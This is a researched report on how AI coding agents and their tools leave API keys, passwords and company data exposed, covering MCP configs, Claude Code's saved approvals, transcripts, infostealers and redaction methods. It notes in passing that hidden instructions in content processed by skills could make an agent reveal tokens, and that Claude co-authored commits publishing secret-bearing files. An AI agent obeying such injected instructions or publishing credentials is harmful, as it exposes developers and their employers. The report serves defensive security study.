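The cloud-security company Wiz found that Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, automatically loaded MCP servers from a project's files, which could let an attacker run code and steal the developer's cloud credentials (*MCP Auto-Execution*). Amazon says in its AWS bulletin *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (23 June 2026) that the attack requires the user to trust the project when prompted. According to The Hacker News (2026), Wiz objected that the user was not asked separately about the tools.

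Both descriptions can be true, because a developer might trust a project enough to read and edit its code without expecting this to start a new program. Amazon's patch reflects this distinction. Amazon Q now flags an untrusted MCP server and lets the developer reject its command before it runs. The fix is in version 1.65.0 of the shared component behind Amazon's plugins for four code editors. AWS recommends version 1.69.0, which also fixes a related flaw involving links to files outside the project.

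These patches restore or add a prompt for the user's approval, but a user who says yes still grants broad permissions. Obsidian Security points out that once a user trusts a project in Claude Code, the project's hooks (commands that run automatically at certain points) can run without further approval.

### Browsers built into coding tools

Many coding tools now contain a small browser in which the agent can preview a web application or read documentation. On 29 October 2026, the company Forever Security published flaws in the embedded browsers of Cursor, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex, Visual Studio Code and Claude Desktop, under the collective name EMBRACE. These flaws gave attackers a route that did not depend on MCP configuration.

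The common cause is that each tool gave its browser abilities that an ordinary browser would never give to a web page (Cornelißen, 2026, *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*). The consequences differed between products and included command execution, file theft and false addresses in the address bar (Ahmed, 2026, *EMBRACE Flaws in 5 AI Coding Tools Enable Code Execution*).

The file-reading flaws are the most relevant to stored credentials. Cornelißen reports them in Codex, Visual Studio Code and Claude Desktop. According to *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Zorz, 2026), a single file could let an attacker read a developer's whole disk in Codex and Visual Studio Code. Neither product had a patch when the research came out.

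Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents, and Cornelißen notes that its report is therefore also advertising. The report's technical documentation is still clear enough to follow. The flaws are in the applications themselves, so a developer who had removed every local tool from their laptop could still have been vulnerable.

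## API keys and passwords stored in files

AI agents and their tools keep working credentials in ordinary files, so a developer's disk usually holds something worth taking if an agent is installed and an attacker can read the files. Some credentials are in the configuration that starts each tool, and some are in the agent application's own database. Others are in a list of commands the user has approved, where few people would expect to find a password.

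### Why the keys end up in readable files

An MCP server often needs a credential to log in to another system on the agent's behalf, as Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* explains. A local tool needs this credential when it starts. The host may launch the tool many times a week, and few users would want to type a password each time, so the easiest solution is to store the credential where the host can find it.

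OAuth's short-lived tokens can reduce the problem, and MCP has supported OAuth since March 2025. But according to Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), some services that people want to connect to agents don't support it, and many tools therefore prompt the user for a long-lived API key instead.

GitGuardian, a company that scans code for leaked credentials, reports that popular MCP set-up guides recommend putting keys directly into configuration files, command-line arguments or connection strings (database addresses that often include a username and password). A new user who follows these instructions exactly can end up with a working key stored in plain text.

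Developers kept credentials in readable files long before they had agents. GitGuardian lists projects' environment variable files, the folder for Amazon cloud credentials and saved command history as places where credentials are kept. Agents have added new places, some of which users may not know about.

### Tool configuration

*Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 MCP servers by the security company Astrix, published in October 2025 as *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025). Astrix found that static keys are far more common than OAuth, and that 79% of API keys reached the server through simple environment variables, which users commonly set in the agent's configuration file.

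Astrix examined the servers' code, so its percentages describe the types of credentials the servers are designed to use. Each server counts once, regardless of how many people use it. The study is good evidence that static keys are normal in this software, but it can't show how many users have one on disk.

Claude Code, for example, stores the user's login session and the configurations of MCP servers the user has added privately in a single file in the home folder, according to Anthropic's documentation. It also automatically backs up its configuration files and keeps the five most recent backups. This protects against data loss, but a backup may still contain a key that the user has since removed from the main file.

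GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 24,008 distinct secrets in MCP-related configuration files on GitHub, the site where many programmers publish their code. Of these, 2,117 (8.8%) were valid. Google API keys made up 19.2% of the valid secrets, and connection strings for PostgreSQL databases made up 14%. Keys for Firecrawl, Perplexity and Brave Search, which agents use to search and read the web, came next with 11% to 12% each.

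A stolen search key mostly costs its owner money, while a stolen database connection string may give a thief access to a company's customer records. The PostgreSQL share amounts to about 300 valid database logins.

Some of the remaining 91% may still work. Owners have presumably cancelled many of those credentials, but GitGuardian says that 46% of the critical secrets it finds, mainly passwords, private keys and custom tokens, cannot be checked automatically. The figure of 2,117 is therefore better treated as a minimum for the files GitGuardian examined.

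GitGuardian's count of keys for AI services is much larger because it covers all kinds of files. The company found 1,275,105 of these keys in changes people published on GitHub in 2025, 81% more than the year before. About 113,000 were for DeepSeek, a Chinese model provider. Keys for AI services made up less than 5% of the 28.65 million new secrets of all kinds.

The total number of leaked secrets rose by 34% in 2025, but the number of commits (saved sets of changes to a project) rose by 43%, so the average commit was slightly less likely to leak a secret. Leaks of AI-service keys grew faster than total leaks or commits, most likely because far more people were using these services.

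GitGuardian also found secrets in 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The 1.5% includes commits that people made with AI, although OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) describes this as a comparison with human developers. GitGuardian warns against blaming the tool alone, since developers decide what to accept and publish. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the fact that Claude Code's users may start more new projects, which need more keys.

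Developers also leave credentials in the configuration files where they write a project's rules for the agent. Radware's *The New .env* found hundreds of public projects with a live password or access key in such a file, including keys for Google Gemini, OpenAI and cloud databases. The files consist of plain prose instructions, which may be why developers didn't think a password could leak from them.

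### Cursor's database

Applications also save credentials on their own, apart from any that users write in configuration files. The security company LayerX reported in April 2026 that Cursor keeps API keys and session tokens in a local database file instead of the operating system's keychain. A session token keeps a user logged in, so a thief who copies it may be able to use the account without the password.

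LayerX found that any Cursor extension (a small add-on, such as a colour theme) could read this database, whatever permissions it declared. LayerX built an extension to demonstrate the problem, which it rated 8.2 out of 10 for severity. A thief could use a stolen OpenAI key to charge usage to the victim, or a stolen session token to use Cursor's services as the victim.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Extension Flaw Exposes Developer API Keys* (2026) describes the exposure as needing no user interaction, which is true only after the user has installed a malicious extension, as LayerX acknowledges. That condition is fairly easy to meet, because users see no warning or permission prompt about credentials during installation.

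Cursor told LayerX that it recognized the issue but that users were responsible for deciding what to trust. In its view, a malicious extension falls within "the same trust boundary as any other local application", since the user has already installed it. LayerX's latest status for the issue, dated 28 April 2026, is "Not Fixed".

Cursor is right about how desktop systems work, since almost any program the developer runs, including the formatter on the hypothetical laptop, could read the same database. But this doesn't explain why Cursor left the keys in an ordinary file instead of the operating system's keychain. LayerX recommends encrypted storage or the keychain, along with strict separation between extensions and credentials.

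Both measures would probably be needed. The macOS keychain's prompt could protect Cursor's keys from the formatter, but it might be less effective against a malicious extension, because the extension runs inside Cursor and its request could look like Cursor's own.

### Saved approvals in Claude Code

Claude Code asks the user before it runs most commands, and the user can answer "Yes, and don't ask again". According to Anthropic's documentation, the first such approval creates a local settings file in the project folder. Claude Code adds a rule to this file, and matching commands then run without a prompt in later sessions.

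When a user permanently approves a command, Claude Code saves a rule. Sometimes the rule is a general pattern that covers, for instance, every command for running the project's tests. Sometimes it is the exact command, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). Commands that connect to a database or a server often include a password, which Claude Code may then save in plain text as part of the rule.

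On the hypothetical laptop, a formatter running in a container with only the project folder attached cannot reach the database password in the agent's configuration. But once the developer has approved a database command in this way, the project folder may hold a second copy of the password, which the formatter can read.

The software-security company Apiiro searched GitHub for public copies of the local settings file from 1 to 3 November 2026 and published its results on 5 November, according to IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026). Apiiro found 104,185 copies, of which 1,122, or about 1.1%, contained at least one secret.

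Apiiro counted a value as a secret if it either matched the known format of a provider's keys (636 values) or was a password or token next to the address of a public server (743 values). An AI reviewer also had to agree that the value was a secret. These criteria exclude passwords for servers inside a company's private network, although such passwords could be very useful to someone who already controls an employee's laptop.

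The researchers also looked at older versions of the file, which stay in a project's history after someone edits or deletes it. They searched a second settings file that teams share on purpose and agent transcripts that people had saved with their code.

| Where Apiiro looked | What it found | Distinct secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Current copies of the local settings file | 1,122 of 104,185 files with a secret | 1,379 |
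| Older versions of that file | 509 repositories with further secrets | 734 |
| Current copies of the shared settings file | 298 of 76,011 files with a secret | Part of the total below |
| All searches, including transcripts | 1,994 repositories | 2,539 |

Several reports confuse the number of files with the number of secrets. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives the number of files, 1,122, as the number of secrets and adds that Apiiro found another 1,160 elsewhere. But Apiiro's total of 2,539 is the sum of 1,160 and 1,379, not 1,160 and 1,122.

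More than a third of the 1,379 secrets open a database directly. Blanco (2026), in *Claude Code guarda comandos con credenciales en el proyecto*, reports 379 database passwords and 122 powerful keys for the database service Supabase, 501 in total. Apiiro also found 43 logins for public servers and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud. The files' owners include 63 organizations. One of these, a database company, had published an administrator's key for its own cloud. Another file contained the owner password for a database of medical records.

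Apiiro did not try any of the credentials or connect to the servers, which would have meant entering other people's systems without permission, so nobody knows how many credentials still worked. One organization that the researchers notified confirmed that its key had been live. The file had been public for at least 217 days in half of the affected projects, and for more than a year in 118 of them.

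The risk appears to grow with use. According to KIberblick's *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (2026), Apiiro found a secret in one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes, but in fewer than one in 500 files smaller than 500 bytes. A file gets longer as its owner approves more commands, so the 1.1% average probably understates the risk for people who have used Claude Code on the same project for months.

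A smaller study than Apiiro's found a higher rate. For *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys*, Lakera searched about 46,500 packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. It found the same settings file 428 times, and 33 of those files, or one in 13, contained credentials. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reported the result in April, more than six months before Apiiro's study.

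The two rates are hard to compare because Lakera's sample was small and people who publish packages may handle more credentials than other GitHub users. Some of the credentials in Lakera's sample were npm publishing tokens, which are particularly dangerous because a thief could use one to release a harmful update under the real author's name.

### How a local file becomes public

Anthropic recognized that users shouldn't publish this file. When Claude Code first writes the file inside a project that uses Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, Claude Code adds it to a list of files that Git ignores on that computer.

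This protection has several gaps. The list belongs to one user on one computer and isn't part of the project, so it doesn't protect a colleague who downloads the project or the same developer on another machine. It may also be missing if the developer turns a folder into a Git project after Claude Code has created the file. And Git keeps tracking any file that someone committed earlier, even if the file is on the list.

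Claude Code itself may also publish the file. Apiiro traced 1,105 of the repositories and found that a commit listing Claude as co-author had changed the file in 539 of them. The researchers conclude that Claude often commits the file. This is plausible, but a co-author line doesn't show what the developer asked for, and a developer who told the agent to commit everything in the folder at least contributed to the mistake.

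Apiiro reproduced the password saving with two recent Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and attributes it to the Claude Code application rather than to a particular model. Of the 16 coding agents the researchers compared, Claude Code was the only one they confirmed as saving complete approved commands to a project file by default. Other companies have evidently found different ways to remember an approval, so agents can ask for approval less often without this exposure.

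### Anthropic's reply

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, responded on 7 November on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. He acknowledged that Claude Code had never removed secrets from saved commands and said the team was "looking into what we can do to prevent this", according to TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026). One option was to build basic secret scanning into the product. He gave no date for a fix.

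Cherny replied that the file should almost never be in a shared project and that the public copies came from people who had created and committed them by hand. But Claude co-authored commits that changed the file in almost half of the repositories that Apiiro traced, which is evidence against this as a general explanation.

Cherny also recommended auto mode, in which classifiers (models that sort requests into categories) handle routine permission prompts, so users have fewer occasions to save an approval. But another commenter pointed out that auto mode can also write sensitive commands to the settings files, which Cherny called a "good catch". According to Anthropic's *Changelog*, auto mode was already the default for some accounts before Apiiro's study.

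The remaining advice was to turn on secret scanning, including GitHub's own. Apiiro had tested two widely used scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, on the 1,122 files. Gitleaks flagged 564, TruffleHog flagged 643, and neither flagged the remaining 215, so both scanners flagged only 300 of the same files. (TechSpot presents the 215 as a share of the secrets, but IT Post makes clear that they are files.) A developer who relied on either scanner alone would have missed more than 40% of the affected files.

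Scanners do well with keys that have a recognizable format. A password that somebody made up can look like any other word in a command, and the saved approvals contain many such passwords. GitHub's own protection has a similar limit, because it blocks an upload only if it recognizes a credential in it. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) found that this roughly halves the rate at which the credentials it recognizes become public. But the working credentials in that study had typically been public for more than two years, and just over half of them were of kinds that GitHub's check doesn't recognize.

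Anthropic had also received warnings before November 2026. TechSpot reports that a user described the problem in Claude Code's public bug tracker in August 2025. Later bug reports added that Claude Code sometimes failed to add the file to the ignore list, or wrote sensitive commands to another file without this protection. The tracker automatically closed all these reports after 60 days without activity, and none led to a fix. *Claude Code 'Don't Ask Again' Leaked 1,122 Secrets* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that critics on Hacker News accused Anthropic of passing the blame to its users.

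Cherny's advice is a reasonable way to keep passwords from being published, but a scanner that stops an upload still leaves the password in the project folder on the laptop, where a compromised formatter can read it. Claude Code could deal with both problems by removing the password before it saves the rule, although it would then need another way to recognize the same command next time.

### Why public counts say little about private machines

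GitGuardian, Apiiro, Radware and Lakera searched places that anyone can read, so their counts measure how often people publish a credential by mistake. A developer who keeps fifty keys in plain-text files but never uploads them doesn't appear in any of these counts, even though a compromised local tool could read every key.

For the same reason, Apiiro's 1.1% is not the share of Claude Code users with a password in their settings file. Most users probably keep the file private, as Anthropic intends, and nobody has searched those copies. People who publish the file may be more careless than average and so have more passwords in it, but developers who work only on private company projects may see less reason to keep passwords out of commands.

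Some evidence suggests that people are less careful in private. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of companies' internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. Internal repositories are still shared projects and don't include everything on a laptop, but the difference suggests that public counts are a poor guide to what people store privately.

Direct evidence of how many secrets individual machines hold is rare, and the best comes from a malware attack in November 2025. The malware, Shai-Hulud 2, spread through software packages and posted the credentials it stole to GitHub, where GitGuardian studied them. The data covered 6,943 compromised machines and contained 33,185 distinct secrets. About 44% of the machines held more than ten secrets, and 5% held more than a hundred.

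These machines were not a random sample. All of them had installed an infected package, and 59% were automated build systems, which often need many credentials, so the numbers for an ordinary developer's laptop could be quite different. The findings still show what an attacker can gather from a machine without tricking any AI model, because the malware only read what was already there.

### Malware that looks for AI credentials

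An infostealer is malware that searches a computer for saved credentials and sends them to its operator. It can usually read much the same files as a compromised local tool, and it doesn't have to exploit a flaw in the agent to do so.

On 15 October 2026, the security company Symantec published a report on Aoki, an infostealer first seen earlier that year. Previous versions took data from browsers, cryptocurrency wallets and password managers, but not files from AI tools. *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) reports that new versions collect these files.

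The newest version that Symantec found takes configuration files from Claude and Codex, and login cookies for Claude's desktop application and ChatGPT. It also takes Amazon cloud credentials and access tokens for GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Gemini and two other coding assistants. One of the Claude files, in the home folder, holds the login session and the privately added MCP servers, so a thief who copies it may get the keys for the user's tools and access to their Claude account.

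Symantec's researchers compare AI keys to payment-card data, because a thief can resell a key or use it at the owner's expense. A key may also give access to the code repositories and cloud services connected to the account. The target list shows what Aoki's operators want to steal, but not how many people they have stolen from. Symantec doesn't know who the operators are, but the many cryptocurrency wallets on the list suggest they are after money.

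## Chat histories and logs that contain secrets

Agent applications record much of what tools print, so transcripts can also contain credentials that nobody typed or meant to save. A developer may not know that these credentials are there, whereas they would know about a key they wrote into a configuration file. On the hypothetical laptop, the two credentials in old transcripts were ones the developer had pasted into prompts, but the agent could have added others by running tools that printed them.

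### How a secret gets into a transcript

Suppose a developer asks an agent why a program can't connect to the test database. The agent runs a command that prints the program's settings, which include the database password. The application adds this output to the conversation and sends it to the model with the next request. The model then writes a command that includes the password to test the connection. When the application saves the session, the transcript contains the password at least twice, although the developer never typed it and may not have noticed it on the screen.

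A coding agent can send a password to the model without any software malfunctioning. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes feeding error messages, failing tests and logs back to the model as a normal part of how coding agents work. The model keeps nothing between requests, so the application usually resends the earlier conversation each time, including any password in it.

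*SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) reports a real case from an audit of agent session logs. A debugging command listed the programs running on a machine, along with the full command that had started each one. One of those commands contained a key for Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service as a fallback value. The key entered the conversation and remained there in later turns.

### Debugging output from agent skills

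Much of this output comes from code that somebody else wrote. An agent skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that helps an agent do a particular job. Like local tools, the scripts commonly run on the user's machine with the user's permissions.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, a large public marketplace. They searched the skills' text and code for signs of credential handling, which left 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate with Claude Code in an isolated container that held fake credentials, three times on an ordinary request and three times with hostile instructions hidden in the content the skill processed. Three reviewers examined the 1,427 skills that behaved suspiciously.

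The reviewers classified 83 skills as malicious and 437 as vulnerable through their developers' carelessness. The vulnerable skills had 1,371 issues, of which 1,007 (73.5%) exposed credentials through console logs, debugging output or responses from online services. The usual cause was a print statement that the developer had added while testing and forgotten to remove. An agent's application captures the printed output and passes it to the model, whereas an ordinary program shows it to the person at the keyboard.

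One skill for Google Workspace printed an access token and a refresh token, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens. Chen and colleagues confirmed in the sandbox that hidden instructions could make the agent reveal both tokens. Another 77 skills put credentials in places such as command-line arguments, where they could appear in a list of running programs like the one in Xia and Park's example.

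The 73.5% is a share of issues, and a single skill can have many. The 1,007 issues came from 352 skills, or about 2% of the sample. The study also counts a credential as leaked if it reaches the model's context, even if no outsider ever sees it. This still matters on a laptop where the application saves the output.

The true number of leaking skills could be higher, since the initial keyword search excluded 8,343 skills without running them and each sandbox run had a two-minute limit. The result also doesn't apply exactly to local MCP tools, because they reserve standard output for messages to the host and normally send debugging text to a separate error stream, which the host may save in a log file.

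### Credentials in 45 real sessions

Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, looked for credentials in transcripts from real work. They used every transcript from GitHub Copilot's agent mode in Visual Studio Code that was available on Khan's computer, which came to 45 sessions and 102,233 records between 23 April and 5 October 2026. They searched for the token formats of GitHub, Amazon's cloud and Slack, the header lines of private keys, and text that assigns a value to a password.

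They found credential-like strings in 1,326 records, spread over 16 of the 45 sessions.

| Type of record | Records with a credential-like string |
|---|---|
| Prompts from the developer | 44 |
| Messages from the agent | 654 |
| Arguments the agent passed to tools | 628 |

The agent therefore wrote about 97% of these records. Khan and Kumar K S conclude that agents repeat secrets in their own messages and pass them into commands. The split has no separate figure for tool output, so it cannot show where each secret first came from. Some may be secrets that the developer pasted once and the agent repeated many times.

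Only 208 matches were high-confidence tokens. They came from 11 sessions and contained just five distinct tokens, so each token appeared about 42 times on average. Someone who deletes only the prompt where they pasted a key would probably leave dozens of other copies. The remaining matches could include real passwords, but a search for password assignments can also pick up sample code and test values.

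The search could also have missed credentials, because the listed token formats don't cover Google API keys or database connection strings, both of which GitGuardian found to be common in tool configurations. One developer using one product is too small a sample to estimate how many people have this problem, and the authors present the work as a pilot. It does show that an experienced user's ordinary transcripts can contain many tokens in valid formats. The authors add that the affected credentials must be replaced before anyone uses the transcripts more widely.

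### What else transcripts contain

A coding agent needs material from the project to do its job. Jha and colleagues write that an application may give the model material such as source files, reported issues, configuration and compiler messages, and a transcript can record any of these. If the agent on the hypothetical laptop queries a customer database to investigate a bug, the results may include names, addresses and orders. The developer may also tell the agent why a feature matters or when the company plans to announce it.

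A file's path can reveal what the file is about, even to someone who never opens it. Xia and Park give an invented example of a path that includes a user's name, a company's name, a folder called "legal" and a document about laying off someone called Bob.

Transcripts can also make a stolen credential more useful. A key alone may not show which account or server it belongs to, but a transcript often contains the command that used it, with the server's address and the result. A company can replace a stolen key, but it can't undo the leak of a plan or customer record.

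### Where copies go and how long they last

The first logged copy of a secret is usually on the user's own disk. According to Anthropic, Claude Code saves anything that passes through a tool, including file contents, command output and pasted text, in a plain-text transcript. Only file permissions protect the transcript, and they don't stop a compromised code formatter that runs as the user from reading it.

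A second copy of the conversation goes to the model provider, which needs it to produce a reply. The provider keeps this copy for a period that depends on the account and its settings. The retention periods below come from Anthropic's description of Claude Code's local files and its *Data usage*, as of May 2026.

| Copy of a Claude Code session | How long it normally lasts |
|---|---|
| Transcript on the user's computer | 30 days, unless the user changes the period |
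| Local transcript of a session started or last continued in Claude Desktop or Cowork | No age limit, unless the user or employer sets one |
| Anthropic's copy, personal account that allows training | 5 years |
| Anthropic's copy, personal account that doesn't allow training | 30 days |
| Anthropic's copy, standard business account | 30 days |
| Transcript sent with the feedback command | 5 years |
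| Transcript shared after a satisfaction survey | Up to 6 months |

Some businesses can arrange for Anthropic to retain nothing. For everyone else, a single session may exist in several copies with different deletion dates. If a user on a 30-day retention plan reports a bug with the feedback command, Anthropic receives the full conversation history and keeps it for five years. These terms also change. Under an August 2025 version of Anthropic's *Data usage*, feedback transcripts were kept for only 30 days.

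The 30-day limit on local transcripts has exceptions too. Claude Code pauses automatic deletion if it can't safely determine the retention period, for instance because it can't read a settings file. It also skips the clean-up in sessions that use a stripped-down mode for scripts. Users can choose not to save transcripts, but then they can't resume a session.

Some people want to keep their logs longer. Willison (2025), a developer with 379 megabytes of Claude Code logs, called the automatic deletion a "nasty default behavior" and explained how to postpone it by 274 years. He keeps the logs because he converts them into readable records of how he built his projects. Anyone who follows his advice also keeps every credential in those logs.

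Other products can also keep local records for months. When the study's data ended in October, Khan's computer still had Copilot sessions from as early as April.

Claude Code has a command that writes a heap snapshot, a copy of the program's memory that helps developers diagnose problems. Anthropic says the snapshot contains the full conversation and any credentials the program held at the time. Neither the automatic clean-up nor the command for purging a project's data removes the snapshot, so a user who runs the purge could reasonably but wrongly believe that the conversation is gone.

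An application can also save its history with permissions that are too loose. Before version 0.16.0, the open-source Hermes Agent stored conversation history and tool data in a file that every account on the computer could read, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-53870* (2026). The flaw matters mainly on a shared server, where it would expose one person's conversations to every other user.

Employers may also hold copies of chat transcripts. *Securing Claude Code* (2026), an article in The Hacker News that promotes the security company Token Security, reports that since August 2026 company security teams have been able to retrieve transcripts of local Claude Code sessions through Anthropic's Compliance API. The transcripts help these teams find out what an agent did, but an attacker who gains access to the teams' records may not need to break into a developer's laptop to read them.

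Transcripts can also become training data or become public. Apiiro found credentials in transcripts that people had published with their code. Cursor shared a limited set of agent traces, or session records, with Fireworks, a company it used to train and run models. The traces, mostly from 2025, came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* (2026), a small number contained unredacted credentials, and an attacker who copied the traces used those credentials to begin a larger breach. Fewer than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed, so even a very low rate of missed secrets was enough to enable the breach. Cursor has since extended its secret scanning to more of its internal data.

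### Redaction before or after storage

Redaction means replacing a sensitive value with something harmless. An application can redact a record before writing it, or a scanner can search the stored records for sensitive values later.

Redacting a secret before the log is written keeps it off the disk and out of later copies. However, the software has to decide quickly, and a wrongly removed value may be gone for good. A later scan can take more time and can run again when a provider introduces a new key format. Until the scan runs, anyone with access to the file can read the secret, and other copies may already exist. A scan can also tell the owner which credential to replace. Silent redaction would leave the owner unaware that the agent had handled the credential, even if the model provider had already received it.

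Claude Code redacts at a third point, before uploading a transcript that a user has agreed to share after a survey. It removes API keys and tokens in known formats. According to Anthropic, it sends source code, file contents and the rest of the conversation unchanged. The original on the user's disk presumably still contains the keys.

Khan and Kumar K S tested redacting data before storage by building a second log of the same 45 sessions. By default, their software leaves out prompts, messages, command text and tool output. It scans what remains for credential patterns and replaces file paths with scrambled codes. The original transcripts contained 1,326 matching records, while the new log contained none and took up about a fifth of the space.

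Most of that improvement probably came from leaving out the text, so the result is weak evidence of how well the scanner would clean a full conversation. The check also counted pattern matches, so it would miss any secret that fits no pattern. Because the software only reads transcripts that Copilot has already saved, the originals stay on the disk with their secrets in them. Copilot would have to redact secrets before saving to protect the laptop from a compromised formatter.

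### How SlotGuard hides values from the model

Agents often need a credential to finish a task, so removing it is difficult. SlotGuard, software that sits between the agent and the model provider, tries to hide the credential's real value while letting the agent finish the task.

SlotGuard first looks for sensitive values in prompts, tool calls and tool output. It replaces a credential with a made-up value in the same format, so that a command containing it still looks valid to the model. In file paths, it hides the parts that identify a person or project but keeps useful parts such as the ".pdf" ending. A table on the user's machine links each replacement to the original. When the model issues a command that needs the credential, SlotGuard checks the command against the table and restores the real value for local use only.

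Xia and Park tested this on 200 synthetic sessions containing 852 planted credentials. Some credentials stood alone, while others were embedded in longer text, split into pieces or repeated in later turns. In a separate test of 200 tasks with four models, they measured whether the agent could still work. The methods they compared included generic redaction, which replaces values with plain labels, and typed placeholders, which name the kind of value and carry a code that lets the software restore it.

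| Method | Planted credentials leaked | Tasks completed, by model |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 93.5% to 100% |
| Generic redaction | Not reported | 2.5% |
| Typed placeholders | 23.5% | 20.5% to 38.5% |
| SlotGuard | 0% | 89.5% to 100% |

The 23.5% is the 200 of 852 credentials that appeared in pieces. The placeholder rules missed all of them, and a version that only replaced secrets with realistic fakes leaked the same 200. SlotGuard stopped the leaks by keeping a record of related values within each session, which let it recognize fragments and later mentions of values it had already processed.

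Zero leaks out of 852 is a strong result on this test, but Xia and Park planted the credentials and knew which forms they took. Real transcripts could contain other forms. They acknowledge that they have not tested SlotGuard on production data, compared it with commercial secret scanners or had a capable attacker try to reconstruct the hidden values.

SlotGuard is designed for a different threat from the compromised formatter. It protects secrets from a model provider that might retain them, and it assumes that the user's machine is safe. The real values remain on that machine, in the table and in the files they came from. If the agent saved only the rewritten conversation, old transcripts would be less useful to a thief, although the study did not measure this.

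### What pattern matching misses

Transcripts are probably harder to scan than the settings files in Apiiro's test, because they mix code, commands, program output and conversation.

The Azure key in Xia and Park's audit was inside a longer shell expression in a list of running programs. A scanner that searches for a key's name followed by an equals sign and a value could miss it. Encoding can also hide secrets from scanners. Chen and colleagues found a skill whose developer had stored a client secret in Base64, a common way of writing data as plain letters and digits. Anyone can decode it, but the encoded text doesn't look like the original secret.

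Patterns do even worse with information that is sensitive because of its meaning. In a test with 30 file names, Xia and Park's rules found only 40% of the sensitive ones, with no false alarms. Adding a small language model that runs on the user's computer raised the share found to 100%. The published scores imply that about one in six names the combined system flagged was harmless, a modest drawback in such a small test.

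Speed is a larger obstacle, because the rules process a typical agent turn in about 14 millionths of a second, while the language model typically takes about three-quarters of a second. SlotGuard therefore treats the model as optional. Running the model on stored transcripts would avoid the delay, but the sensitive text would already be on disk.

### The cost of removing too much

Removing anything suspicious to avoid missing secrets can prevent a working agent from completing its tasks. With generic redaction, the completion rate was 2.5%, or five tasks out of 200. A model that sees a label in place of a key may conclude that the key is missing, or may copy the label into a command that then fails.

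Replacing secrets with identical labels also causes trouble for people who read the record later. A developer investigating a failed login may need to know whether the agent used the old key or the new one, and identical labels would hide this. Giving each secret its own consistent label would distinguish the keys without revealing them.

In their own research, Khan and Kumar K S wrote rules to classify agents' actions so they could measure how often agents checked their work after editing code. One rule wrongly counted copying a file to another machine as running it. Khan found the mistake only by reading the raw sequence of tool calls, and writes that it would not have been visible in "aggregate rates". The redacted record leaves out command text by default, so an auditor who had only that record would probably have missed the error.

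Security investigations also need detail, because after a theft a company has to work out which credentials the stolen transcripts contained. It can't do that from a record with every value removed. SlotGuard's stable labels would help within one session, but the labels for paths and names depend on a secret key that changes with each session, so that outsiders can't directly match them across conversations. An investigator tracing one credential through months of work would have the same problem unless the company had kept the tables that link replacements to real values, and those tables would be another store of secrets to protect.

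## Internal company records reached through connected services

A transcript contains only the records an agent has already fetched. Most of a company's tickets, customer records and source code are on servers elsewhere, but an employee's laptop usually has working connections to some of those servers. The developer in the hypothetical example installed the ticket-tracker connector on the laptop so that the agent could read tickets, and an attacker who controls the formatter may be able to read them too.

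### Three routes from the laptop

The attacker can copy the connector's access token from the agent's configuration. They can then usually send requests to the ticket tracker from any computer, even if the laptop is switched off, until the token expires or someone cancels it. The tracker logs these requests under the developer's name because the token belongs to the developer's account. The log usually also includes the network address they came from, which would be unfamiliar.

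Markovic (2026), in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*, describes the 2025 theft of OAuth tokens that customers had granted to Drift, an AI chat tool. The attackers used the tokens to take data from hundreds of companies' accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records. The tokens came from the supplier's systems rather than employees' laptops, but a token stolen from a laptop would work the same way.

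Another route is to use a connection that is already signed in, without copying the token. For example, the developer's version-control program normally uses its saved login no matter which program on the account starts it. The code repository then receives a request under the developer's name, from the usual laptop and program. Only an odd hour or an unusually large download might attract attention. This access lasts only while the laptop is on and the connection stays signed in.

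The attacker can also read local copies of records that the agent fetched earlier, such as tickets in an old transcript or a customer list saved in the project folder. The formatter reads these files without contacting any company service, so the ticket tracker's log doesn't record the theft. The log may show the original download, perhaps weeks earlier, under the developer's name. The copies may be out of date, but cancelling the token doesn't protect them.

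| Route | Name in the service's log | Other clues | What ends the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied token | The token's owner | An unfamiliar network address | Cancelling the token, or its expiry |
| Signed-in connection | The account that is signed in | Unusual times or amounts | Signing out, or switching off the laptop |
| Local copies | None for the theft itself | A record of opened files, if the company keeps one | Deleting the copies |

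### Whose name appears in the logs

Requests from the developer, the agent and the compromised formatter can all look the same in the ticket tracker's log. Some services also record which application or token was used for each request. That would distinguish the developer's browser from the connector, but a thief who had copied the connector's token would still look like the connector.

An investigator could compare the tracker's log with the agent's transcripts. If the log shows 400 ticket downloads one night and no transcript contains a matching tool call, the agent probably didn't make them. The comparison isn't conclusive, since the transcripts are ordinary files that an attacker with the developer's permissions could change.

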